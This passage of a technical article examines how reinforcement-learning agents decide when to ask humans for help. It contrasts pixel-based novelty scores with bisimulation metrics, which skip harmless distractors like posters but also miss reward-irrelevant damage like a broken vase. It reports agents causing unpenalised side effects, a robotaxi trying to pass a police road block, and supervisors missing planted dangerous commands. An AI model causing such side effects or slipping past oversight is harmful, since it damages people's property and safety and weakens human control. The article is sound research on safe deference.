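# Behavioural novelty scores: fewer false alarms from distractors, and the side effects they miss

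## Agents that ask for help when a state looks unfamiliar

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Agents tend to do well in situations like those they trained on but behave unpredictably in others, and no training set covers everything a robot will meet in a real building or street. One safeguard is deference, in which the agent hands the decision to a human or a more capable agent when a situation looks unfamiliar.

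To ask for help at the right moments, the agent needs a novelty score, which measures how far its current situation is from those it saw in training. Some scores compare camera images, so they treat new wallpaper as a large change. Others use a behavioural metric, which counts two situations as close if they lead to the same rewards. These scores keep the agent from asking for help over wallpaper, but they also miss the many harms that a reward usually leaves out.

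### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot carries a parcel down a corridor and earns a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. A poster on the wall changes from one episode (one run from pick-up to delivery) to the next. The robot can go the long way round or take a shortcut, where it could knock over and break a vase. The reward does not depend on the poster or the vase, and breaking the vase does not slow the robot.

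The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper points out that a reward covering only one aspect of the surroundings implicitly gives no weight to the others.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it still holds the parcel, which poster hangs on the wall, and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as rolling one step in some direction, and it leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability. The training reward is the number the agent receives after each action during training. The discount factor,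 a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery five steps away is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and one eight steps away is worth about 0.43. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. If the shortcut takes five steps and the long way takes eight, that policy takes the shortcut whether or not there is a vase in the way.

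Strictly, the robot receives camera images, not states. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025), a large comparison of methods for learning behavioural metrics, assumes that every image belongs to exactly one underlying state. The corridor example makes the same assumption for simplicity. Suppose the shortcut was clear throughout training, and that somebody later put the vase there and hung a poster the robot has never seen.

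### Why ask, and why a distance

The main reason for an agent to ask for help is that some errors can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, and trying one to find out may be the irreparable mistake. It can avoid this risk by asking a mentor who knows the answer.

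An agent that asks about everything is of little use, though, and asking only rarely is hard to do safely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of requests falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would never cause one. Their construction divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that a few requests miss most of them, and the mentor's answer in one region provides no information about the others.

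The same paper also shows that an agent can bring both the rate at which it asks for help and its extra risk relative to the mentor towards zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The agent does this mainly by asking whenever its current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take.

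Both papers rely on an assumption called local generalization. In the 2024 version, copying the mentor's action from another situation lowers the payoff by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. The agent can therefore safely rely on experience from nearby situations, but may not be able to rely on experience from distant ones. The proof assumes only that a suitable distance measure exists, so an engineer building such an agent still has to choose one.

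### The deference rule

Once there is a distance, the usual rule has four steps.

1. Let the trained agent run in ordinary conditions and store the states it meets. Usually the store holds representations: an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, processes each image, and the agent keeps the lists.
2. In a new state, compute the distance to the nearest stored state. This distance is the novelty score.
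3. Compute the same score for a batch of held-out training states, meaning states from the same ordinary conditions that did not go into the store. Sort these scores and take a high percentile, often the 95th, as the threshold.
4. If the score of the new state exceeds the threshold, ask for help. Otherwise follow the policy.

The held-out batch matters because each stored state is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold computed from the stored states' own scores would be far too low. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a monitor of this kind for drones and simulated cars, avoids the problem by scoring each stored observation against all the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance to the k-th nearest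 neighbour instead of the first, with k = 50 in one experiment. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) restates that method with an explicit error rate. The user first chooses what share of familiar data the detector may wrongly reject, and that share determines the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out states, the 95th percentile is roughly the 950th score in ascending order, and 50 states lie above it. New states from the same ordinary conditions will exceed it at about the same rate, so an agent that uses it as a threshold will ask for help in about 5% of ordinary states. A robot that makes one decision per second would ask about 180 times in an uneventful hour, probably in bursts, because consecutive states are similar. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would cut that to three or four requests, but a state would then have to be stranger before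 the robot asked for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) confirmed that percentiles can control the request rate in this way in a video game, where an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next action made requests in very nearly the intended share of steps.

Other systems also use a threshold but apply it to something else. The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) turns to an expert when its uncertainty passes a percentile of its own past values, then follows the expert for several consecutive steps. *When to ASK* (2026) uses a language model as the helper and sets the threshold from the uncertainty observed during training.

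In all these designs, the percentile fixes the request rate only in ordinary states. How often the agent asks once the surroundings change, and how many dangerous states fall below the threshold, depend on the distance.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the agent defers in a state where it would have acted well and harmlessly. A miss occurs when the agent does not defer and goes on to do harm or pursue the wrong goal. Both definitions depend on what the agent would do, not on how new the state is. The 5% of requests in ordinary states are mostly false alarms, but a request about a state unlike anything in the store is also a false alarm if the policy would have handled it. Sinha and colleagues build the same distinction into their system. Their novelty score only flags an unusual observation, and a slower language model then judges whether it is a hazard, since many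 unusual observations are not.

Neighbouring fields can use the same terms differently. Sun and colleagues work on image classification, where no agent acts or causes damage, and they count a "false positive" when the detector accepts a novel image as familiar. That is closer to a miss than to a false alarm. Their results show how much the encoder matters. For each encoder, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With a standard encoder, an average of 29% of the images from five unrelated collections also passed. With an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, 11% did.

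False alarms use up what Trinh and colleagues call "the supervisor's time and effort". How much that matters depends on the application, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a penalty for each step under the expert's control, as a fraction of the average reward per step. At the highest penalty, an agent that always defers to the expert ends up with a total reward of about zero.

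Requests can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. A request was a false alarm if the car would have crossed safely without help. A 5% budget for ordinary days doesn't prevent such a spike, because an unusual event can affect many cars at once.

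False alarms can also make a supervisor less attentive to real ones. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) gathers figures from other kinds of alarm. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and report that 83% are false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and staff respond measurably more slowly to the real ones as a result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for the company's own automated checker, reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A supervisor who has approved dozens of requests about harmless distractors may well approve a harmful side effect too.

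When an agent misses an unfamiliar state and doesn't ask for help, the resulting harm may be permanent. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police road block. Whatever the car's software registered at that moment, somebody else should have been deciding in a situation like that.

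Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed dangerous states, but it cannot change how the score ranks states. If a harmless state scores higher than a dangerous one, any threshold low enough to flag the dangerous state also flags the harmless one.

### Generic and behavioural scores

A generic score does not use the training reward. The crudest kind compares images pixel by pixel. More recent ones, such as the monitor of Sinha and colleagues, compare representations from an encoder pretrained on a large, general collection of images or text. These scores can respond to a vase on the floor without anyone having foreseen that it would matter, but they can also respond to irrelevant changes. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, describe the same problem in agents that learn by reconstructing camera images,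 which in a driving task have to reproduce the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights. The choice of encoder affects how much the score responds to each kind of change, in ways that are hard to predict. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation and the distance measure.

A behavioural score uses a reward-based measure of distance called a behavioural metric, or an encoder trained to reproduce one. Under such a metric, two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. In the strict version that Freed and colleagues explain, two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards and every action leads from them to equivalent states. The standard behavioural metric, the bisimulation metric, measures how close states are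 to equivalent, and assigns distance zero to states that no sequence of rewards distinguishes. The score collapses such states, treating them as one. Engineers want this when states differ only in leaves or wallpaper, and they don't have to list what is irrelevant because the reward determines it.

In the corridor, an ideal trigger would never fire because of the poster, however new or large it was. It would fire because of the vase when the robot was about to turn into the shortcut, since a request for help after the crash would come too late to save the vase. If the robot were taking the long way round, the trigger would not fire for the vase either, because the robot does no harm on that route.

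Neither kind of score guarantees that an agent will ask for help at the right times. Suppose a generic score gives the new poster, which fills half the camera image, a novelty of 8 and the small vase a novelty of 3. A threshold of 5 then produces a false alarm for the poster and misses the vase, while a threshold of 2 detects the vase but also triggers a request for every new poster. A bisimulation metric gives both changes a novelty of 0, because neither affects when the parcel arrives or how much reward it earns. This removes the false alarm but ensures that the agent misses the vase. If breaking the vase counts as a loss, the metric also violates the assumption behind the guarantee that Plaut and colleagues proved. Under that assumption, copying the right action from a state at distance zero does no harm, but copying "go straight on" from the clear floor breaks the vase.

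## Which state differences a behavioural metric ignores

The new poster and the vase both score zero because of how the bisimulation metric is defined. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) introduced the metric as a graded version of the strict equivalence between states. When outcomes are uncertain, that equivalence requires their probabilities to match exactly. This is too strict for practical use because engineers usually estimate probabilities from data, and even a difference in the sixth decimal place makes two states count as different. A distance can instead grow smoothly with the size of the difference.

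### The definition

The metric compares two states s and t under each action a, adds the gap in reward to the gap in where the action leads, and keeps the largest total:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions. If each action leads to only one next state, W is the distance d between the two next states.

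We can model the last stretch of the robot's shortcut as a row of cells, with γ = 0.9. In each cell the robot can roll forward, roll back or wait. It earns 1 for rolling into the goal cell with the parcel, then stays there and earns nothing more. For the pairs below, rolling back or waiting never gives a larger total than rolling forward, so the table shows only rolling forward.

| States compared | Reward gap | Next states | Distance |
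|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and one step away | 1 | Goal and goal | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Goal and two steps away | 0 | Goal and one step away | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| One and two steps away | 1 | Goal and one step away | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Same cell, vase intact and vase broken | 0 | Same cell, differing at most in the vase | 0 |
| Same cell, old poster and new poster | 0 | Same cell, differing only in the poster | 0 |

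The distance is 1.9 even though one extra step hardly matters to the robot. This definition counts the current step's reward in full, so the position one step away is worth 1 and the position two steps away is worth 0.9, a difference of only 0.1. But the two deliveries happen at different steps, so their rewards never cancel, and the distance is the sum of the two values. The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference in the best total training reward the agent could earn from them, so a small distance guarantees that these totals are similar. But the distance can be much larger than that difference, so two states can be far apart even when their totals are close.

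Ferns and colleagues suggested weighting the reward gap by 1 − γ, which would change the corridor distances to 0.1, 0.09 and 0.19. Later authors usually give it a weight of 1, as here. The choice doesn't affect a deference rule with a percentile threshold, because the 1 − γ weight shrinks every distance by the same factor.

### Matching uncertain outcomes

When an action can have several outcomes, the Wasserstein distance is calculated by matching them. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a shipping problem, where one distribution gives the supply of probability at each state and the other gives the demand. Each shipment counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total among all plans that meet the demand.

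Suppose the robot reaches the corridor by one of two lifts. Whatever the robot does, lift A lets it out one step from the goal with probability 0.8 and two steps away with probability 0.2. For lift B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The optimal plan for turning the first distribution into the second leaves probability 0.6 at one step and 0.2 at two steps, and moves the remaining 0.2 from one step to two steps. The distance between those two positions is 1.9, so the total is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. A robot in lift A is therefore 0.9 × 0.38, or about 0.34, from a robot in lift B.

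Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, recast such definitions as games between a challenger and a matcher. In the game for the standard metric, one copy of the robot starts in each of the two states. The challenger picks one action for both copies and collects the difference between their rewards. The matcher decides how to pair the possible outcomes, and one of the pairs is selected at random. After each round, the game ends with probability 1 − γ; otherwise, it continues from the selected pair. The distance between the two states is what the challenger can expect to win if both players do their best.

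The lax bisimulation metric can match an action in one state with a different action in the other, so it treats a corridor and its mirror image as the same. Lax distances are never larger than the standard ones, so it ignores every difference the standard metric ignores and sometimes more.

### Why reward-irrelevant features have distance zero

The distance d appears on both sides of its own definition, because W depends on it. Ferns and colleagues solve the equation by starting with a distance of 0 between all states and repeatedly putting the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. After one round only immediate rewards count, so the distance between the goal and the position two steps away is still 0. After the second round it reaches its final value of 0.9. Because γ is below 1, the distances converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.9 and the original weights, 44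 rounds bring every distance within 0.01 of its final value.

Now split each state into two parts, u and v, and suppose that

- the reward depends only on u and the action, and
- the probability of each next u depends only on the current u and the action.

In the corridor, u contains the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel, and v contains the poster and the condition of the vase. Any two states with the same u are then at distance 0, however much they differ in v. The proof goes through the calculation round by round.

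1. At the start all distances are 0, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds after n rounds. Take two states with the same u, and any action. Their rewards are equal, so the reward gap is 0.
3. The next u has the same distribution for both states. Match the outcomes so that both states always receive the same next u, and let each state's next v follow its own probabilities. This is a valid matching, since each state's outcomes keep the probabilities they had.
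4. The states in every matched pair have the same u, so after n rounds they are at distance 0. The matching costs nothing, and W is 0.
5. The same goes for every action, so the largest total is also 0 and the claim holds after n + 1 rounds. It therefore holds after every round, and for the distance on which the rounds settle.

In the game, the challenger never collects anything as long as the matcher keeps pairing outcomes with the same u. This holds without a discount factor below 1, so the metric ignores the same features in the undiscounted tasks, such as reaching a goal, that Zurek and colleagues set out to cover.

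A behavioural metric merges more states when the reward depends on fewer features of them. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that if the reward is the same everywhere, bisimulation merges all states into one. A behavioural score would then be 0 in every situation, and the agent would never ask for help.

The metric is slightly stricter than a comparison of reward sequences, as Luo and colleagues note. Suppose the robot comes to two doors, only one of which will open. In one building, a lamp shows which door it is. In another, which door opens is random and settled only when the robot pushes. A fixed plan such as "forward, then left" succeeds half the time in either building, but a robot that responds to the lamp always succeeds in the first. The metric therefore separates the two buildings, although every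 fixed plan earns the same in both. The metric keeps information that helps the robot earn the training reward but ignores information that would only help it avoid breaking something.

### Noise, and things the agent can break

Researchers usually state the collapse result for features that the agent cannot influence. The standard setting is the exogenous block Markov decision process, which Efroni and colleagues introduced. As in the corridor, each observation belongs to one underlying state, but here the state has two parts. The endogenous part responds to the agent's actions. The exogenous part changes independently of those actions and affects neither the endogenous part nor the reward. In their example, an agent walks through a park beside a pond. Its position on the path is endogenous, while the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are exogenous. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for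 control tasks with visual distractors, counts the camera viewpoint, the background and the colour of the simulated robot as exogenous. For driving, it counts scenery as exogenous but all vehicles and obstacles as endogenous.

Luo and colleagues prove the collapse in this setting for noise whose next state depends only on its current state. The proof above doesn't need that restriction. The next v may depend on the action, on u, or on anything else, as long as v never affects u or the reward. The poster is exogenous noise. The vase is not, because the robot can break it, but the proof still covers it because a broken vase doesn't change the robot's progress or reward. The theorem therefore guarantees that the metric ignores any damage that doesn't reduce the robot's reward, along with the noise.

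Choosing a different split between the two parts doesn't help. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that an environment can allow several valid splits, and a wall clock that runs the same whatever the robot does could go in either part. But the vase has to be endogenous in every valid split, since what happens to it depends on the robot. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses the same strict definition, under which noise does not interact with the endogenous part.

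Luo and colleagues say the bisimulation metric achieves perfect denoising, which they define as an encoder giving observations the same representation if and only if they have the same endogenous part. Their proof shows only that states with the same endogenous part get the same representation. It doesn't show that states with different endogenous parts get different ones, and the corridor is a counterexample, because the states with an intact and a broken vase differ in their endogenous part but are at distance 0. Luo and colleagues also describe the endogenous part as the task-relevant part, which fits simulated robots on an empty floor better than a robot among breakable objects.

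*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies each feature separately by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and frightens away a bird resting nearby, while a plane crosses the sky. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the features of a driving task in the same way. The table combines examples from both papers with those from the corridor.

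| | Affects the training reward (the metric keeps it) | Does not affect it (the metric collapses it) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can control it | Curtain; speed of the car; position of the robot | Bird; music and ornaments in the car; vase |
| The agent cannot directly control it | Weather; surrounding vehicles | Plane; distant scenery; poster |

Wang and colleagues write that an agent can safely discard information about the bird, which is correct if the agent's only aim is to earn reward. The same amount of light enters the room whether the bird flies off or hits the window, so the behavioural distance between the two outcomes is 0.

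An encoder that keeps everything the agent can control could capture hazards that the reward does not penalise, but it would also keep harmless details. The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues propose needs no reward. It learns to predict which sequence of actions led to an observation, so it has to retain whatever the actions changed. Trained among vases, such an encoder could separate intact ones from broken ones and still ignore posters. It would also retain the music and the ornaments, which the agent can change without doing harm.

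An exact behavioural score can still produce false alarms, because the metric keeps features that change the reward even when they call for no change in behaviour. Other vehicles change what a driver should do, but for someone opening a curtain to let in light, the weather changes only how much light comes in, and opening the curtain is the right action anyway. Similarly, if today's parcel gives a reward of 2 instead of 1, the position one step from the goal is at distance 1 from its usual counterpart, although the robot should do exactly what it always does.

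### Hazards that reach the reward

A behavioural metric still separates states that differ in a hazard if the hazard affects the reward, even indirectly. Suppose the broken glass traps the robot's wheels for one step just before the goal. The trapped robot earns nothing on its next move, while an unhindered one delivers its parcel, and the distance between the two states is 1.9. A hazard can also affect the reward by ending the episode. If a stairwell has opened in the floor two steps from the goal, a robot that rolls forward falls and earns nothing afterwards, and the state is 0.9 from the one with a solid floor. With a penalty of 0.2 for breakage, the state just before the crash would be 0.2 from its counterpart without a vase. Metrics over several rewards extend this idea.

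These figures compare each state with its own counterpart, whereas a novelty score uses the nearest state in the whole store. A robot that has fallen to the bottom of the stairwell and one that has just delivered its parcel will both receive no further reward, so the distance between their states is 0. If the store includes completed deliveries, the fallen robot's state counts as familiar and triggers no request. A request at that point would be too late to save the robot, but it could still bring help for anyone the robot fell on.

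### Metrics that follow the policy

Comparing states under every action is expensive, and impractical for robots whose actions are continuous, such as motor forces. Most practical methods therefore use a policy-dependent metric, which replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions the current policy would take:

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W(P(s), P(t))

Here r(s) is the policy's average immediate reward in state s, and P(s) is the distribution of next states under the policy. This metric looks like a better fit for deference, which depends on what the agent would actually do. But it is no longer certain to collapse irrelevant features. Luo and colleagues prove that it does so for policies that ignore the noise, and they give a counterexample showing that even an optimal policy may not ignore it.

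Their counterexample also applies to the corridor. Suppose the robot can either use a nearby drop-off for an immediate reward of 0.9, or move on and use the normal one for a reward of 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9 both options are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy may choose the nearby drop-off under the old poster and the normal one under the new poster. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9. After that step, the robot has finished in one case and is one step from the goal in the other. Those states are at distance 1, so the total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The bisimulation metric still gives 0. The policy-dependent score would therefore bring back the false alarm over the poster. That alarm might still be worth investigating, since a policy that changes its choice because of a poster may do so again where the two options are not equally good.

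A policy-dependent metric can also miss a hazard that the bisimulation metric detects. For example, the glass that holds the wheels for one step might trap the robot five steps from the goal. If the policy always rolls forward, the trapped robot has the same future as an unhindered robot six steps from the goal, because each spends one step without reward and is then free and five steps away. The policy-dependent distance between them is 0, and the store almost certainly contains the position six steps away. The bisimulation metric distinguishes them because rolling back would take the unhindered robot to seven steps from the goal but leave the trapped one where it is.

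Averaging rewards can also hide differences between states. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two states in which a policy chooses evenly between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1, but the action that earns 1 differs between the states. Both averages are ½, so the distance is 0 even though the policy behaves differently. They propose averaging the differences between individual rewards instead, which gives a reward gap of ½. But the formula also gives a gap of ½ between the first state and itself, so the gap partly reflects how random the rewards are.

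The MICo distance, a variant that takes less computation to estimate, shares this problem. It pairs outcomes at random instead of finding the matching with the smallest average distance. Two robots that both use lift A come out at different positions with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Under a policy that rolls forward, the MICo distance from lift A to itself is therefore 0.9 × 0.32 × 1.9, or about 0.55. A novelty score that used this distance directly would be high wherever the future is uncertain, even in places the agent had visited many times.

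### What a learned encoder adds

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to calculate a behavioural metric exactly. The running time of Ferns and colleagues' method grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take over ten thousand times as long. Engineers instead train an encoder so that distances between its representations approximate a behavioural metric. The training procedure draws pairs of past experiences and computes a target distance for each pair, equal to the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the next representations. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between the current representations closer to that target.

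The result can differ from the exact metric in several ways. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, examined the influential method Deep Bisimulation for Control. It uses a more convenient form of the Wasserstein distance, mixes two ways of measuring the distance between representations, and relies on a learned model of where actions lead. These changes violate the conditions under which earlier authors had proved that a unique metric exists. Luo and colleagues add that the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the policy, and that other training objectives shape the same encoder. They also warn that some methods limit the distances an encoder can express. One uses a measure that can't exceed 2, although the true distance can be as large as 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9.

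A reward as rare as the robot's makes training harder. Until the first delivery every reward is 0, so an encoder that gives all states the same representation meets its targets perfectly. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that such an encoder can merge states before the agent has found the rewards that distinguish them. They add a bonus for surprising outcomes and train the encoder to predict which action the agent took. Both additions use information other than the training reward, so the encoder no longer ignores exactly what the metric ignores, and it may retain some of what the agent can influence.

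For a novelty score, the most important difference involves things the robot never met in training. The collapse proof covers every state of the environment, including those the robot has not visited, but an encoder learns only from the images the robot has collected. If the poster changed from episode to episode, training pushed the encoder to ignore posters, and it may ignore new ones as well; how well encoders do this has to be tested by experiment. If no training image contained a vase, the training targets did not specify how the representation should respond to one. As Luo and colleagues put it, an agent "has no reason to denoise observations outside its training distribution".

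The first vase may therefore score high or low, depending on how the network happens to extrapolate. If a learned behavioural score flagged a vase in a test, an engineer would have little reason to expect it to flag a glass door or a sleeping cat. More varied training data could even make the problem worse. If the robot had broken a few vases during training without losing reward, training would have pushed the representations of intact and broken vases together, and the score would have moved closer to zero, the value the exact metric assigns.

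## Visual distractors and false alarms

An exact behavioural metric gives a new poster a novelty of zero. But a robot has to rely on a learned encoder, and only experiments can show whether that encoder ignores posters that were not in its training data. Experiments must also measure how often other novelty scores raise an alarm over harmless changes. Most of the evidence on these false alarms comes from image classification, where a detector decides whether a picture belongs to one of the classes a network has learned.

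### How often ordinary detectors flag harmless changes

A picture can be unfamiliar to a classifier in two ways. It may show a new class of thing, such as a letter when the network was trained only on digits, and then every answer the network can give is wrong. Or it may show a known class in a new style, such as a 7 on a house front instead of on paper. A useful detector would reject the letter and accept the 7.

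Older tests mostly left out pictures with a changed style or counted them as novel. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted them as familiar. They used a common measure of detectors, which is how often a randomly chosen novel picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Yang, Zhou and Liu tested how well detectors could tell digits from letters, using a small network trained to read handwritten digits. When all the digits were handwritten, a detector based on the network's confidence in its top answer rated the letter as more novel in 89% of digit-letter pairs. The energy score, which pools the network's outputs for all classes, did so in 99.7%. They then added digits from two other collections, one of them photographs of house numbers. The rates fell to 33% and 25%, so both detectors usually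 rated a digit as more novel than a letter. With the threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the digits, the energy detector also accepted 99.99% of the letters.

The same thing happened in a medical test, where the network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one regional archive and X-rays from two other sources counted as familiar. When the task was to pick out CT scans, the confidence detector ranked only 11% of pairs correctly. Yang, Zhou and Liu intend rejected images to go to a human, so this detector would send staff ordinary X-rays from another hospital and let CT scans through. The detectors did better on photographs of ten kinds of object, where the confidence score still ranked about 72% of pairs correctly on the harder new classes.

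These figures overstate the number of false alarms because a picture in a new style counted as familiar even if the network misread it. If a network trained on handwriting misreads a house number, rejecting the picture is the right decision.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) avoid this problem in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes, chosen by hand to resemble the photographs in ImageNet-1K, a standard training collection, in everything but subject. They set the threshold for each of seven detectors so that it rejected 75% of these new photographs. They then counted how many pictures each detector rejected even though the network had classified them correctly. The table gives the percentages for four of the detectors.

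| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | Drawings, toys and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| Distance to class averages | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

Every rejection in the table is the classifier equivalent of a false alarm, because the network had classified the picture correctly. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, the basis of the usual deference rule, did worst on both kinds of altered picture. Sun and colleagues showed that its results depend heavily on the encoder, so a better encoder might reduce these false alarms.

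Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the three newer detectors they examined reacted more strongly to renditions, such as cartoons, than to photographs of new classes, even when a separately trained encoder placed both groups at the same distance from the training images. They matched the groups to check whether the detectors reacted this way only because a cartoon differs more from a photograph than one photographed object differs from another. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but two of those detectors, which had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures, rated the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only about 61%.

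Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. On untrained networks with random weights, the detectors tended to flag blurry pictures as novel and accept noisy ones.

The simplest detector, which uses only the network's confidence in its decision, produced the fewest false alarms on altered pictures. This fits the idea behind behavioural scores, that a score should depend on the task and not on appearance. But the detectors that measured distances between the networks' representations still reacted to style, even though all the networks had been trained on the task with class labels. Training an encoder for a task is therefore not enough to make distances in its representation insensitive to details that are irrelevant to the task.

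OpenOOD v1.5, a larger benchmark from 2023, adopted the full-spectrum test and also found that detectors do much worse on it than on the traditional test. The networks in these experiments are small by today's standards, and distractors may affect larger pretrained encoders less.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The claim that a learned encoder can ignore distractors because they don't affect reward goes back largely to Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020). The method follows the training procedure already described, in which the target distance for a pair of past experiences is the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the next representations. According to Luo and colleagues, the method estimates the distance between the next representations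 using a second network, which predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for each number in the next representation. The method squares the differences between the two experiences' means and between their spreads, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Training then shrinks the squared gap between the current distance and the target.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the predicted means differ by 0.4 in one dimension, and the spreads differ by 0.3. The distance between the predictions is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. If the two representations are 1.25 apart, they are 0.2 short of the target, so the squared error is 0.04 and training pushes them further apart.

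Two images of the robot in the same position but in front of different posters have equal rewards. If the predicted next representations are as far apart as the current ones, the target is 0.9 times the current distance, so training pulls the two together. Enough repetitions bring the distance close to zero, as the exact metric requires. But the pull can be weak. Luo and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which puts the target only 1% below the current distance. Two random experiences also rarely show the same position, so the encoder has to learn to ignore posters mostly from pairs that differ in other ways too.

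The method also trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next representation. If the trained encoder ignores posters, any of the three training tasks could be the reason. Early evaluations could not show which one. Most placed simulated robots in front of greyscale videos, switched to new videos for the test, and reported only how much reward the robot earned.

A later paper on behavioural metrics, *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), groups observations by their approximate bisimulation distance to a set of learned reference points. This improved two popular learning algorithms on simulated robots with several visual distractions at once. The paper also reports how well the groups matched the robot's physical position. The match improved throughout training, while it stayed poor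 for an earlier clustering method that did not use reward. Reward therefore seems to have helped the encoder organise images by what the robot was doing, which supports the basic idea. But the two methods differ in more than the metric, and neither measurement is a count of alarms.

### What the large comparison found

Luo and colleagues set out to separate the effect of the metric from everything around it. They tested five methods that learn a behavioural metric:

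- Deep Bisimulation for Control;
- the revised version by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, without its exploration bonus and its action prediction;
- MICo;
- SimSR, which builds on MICo and measures the angle between representations;
- RAP, which corrects the reward gap for randomness in the policy's choices.

They compared these with two methods that use no metric. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learning algorithm that trains its encoder only by learning to earn reward. DeepMDP adds reward prediction and self-prediction. Self-prediction trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the next representation from the current one and the action.

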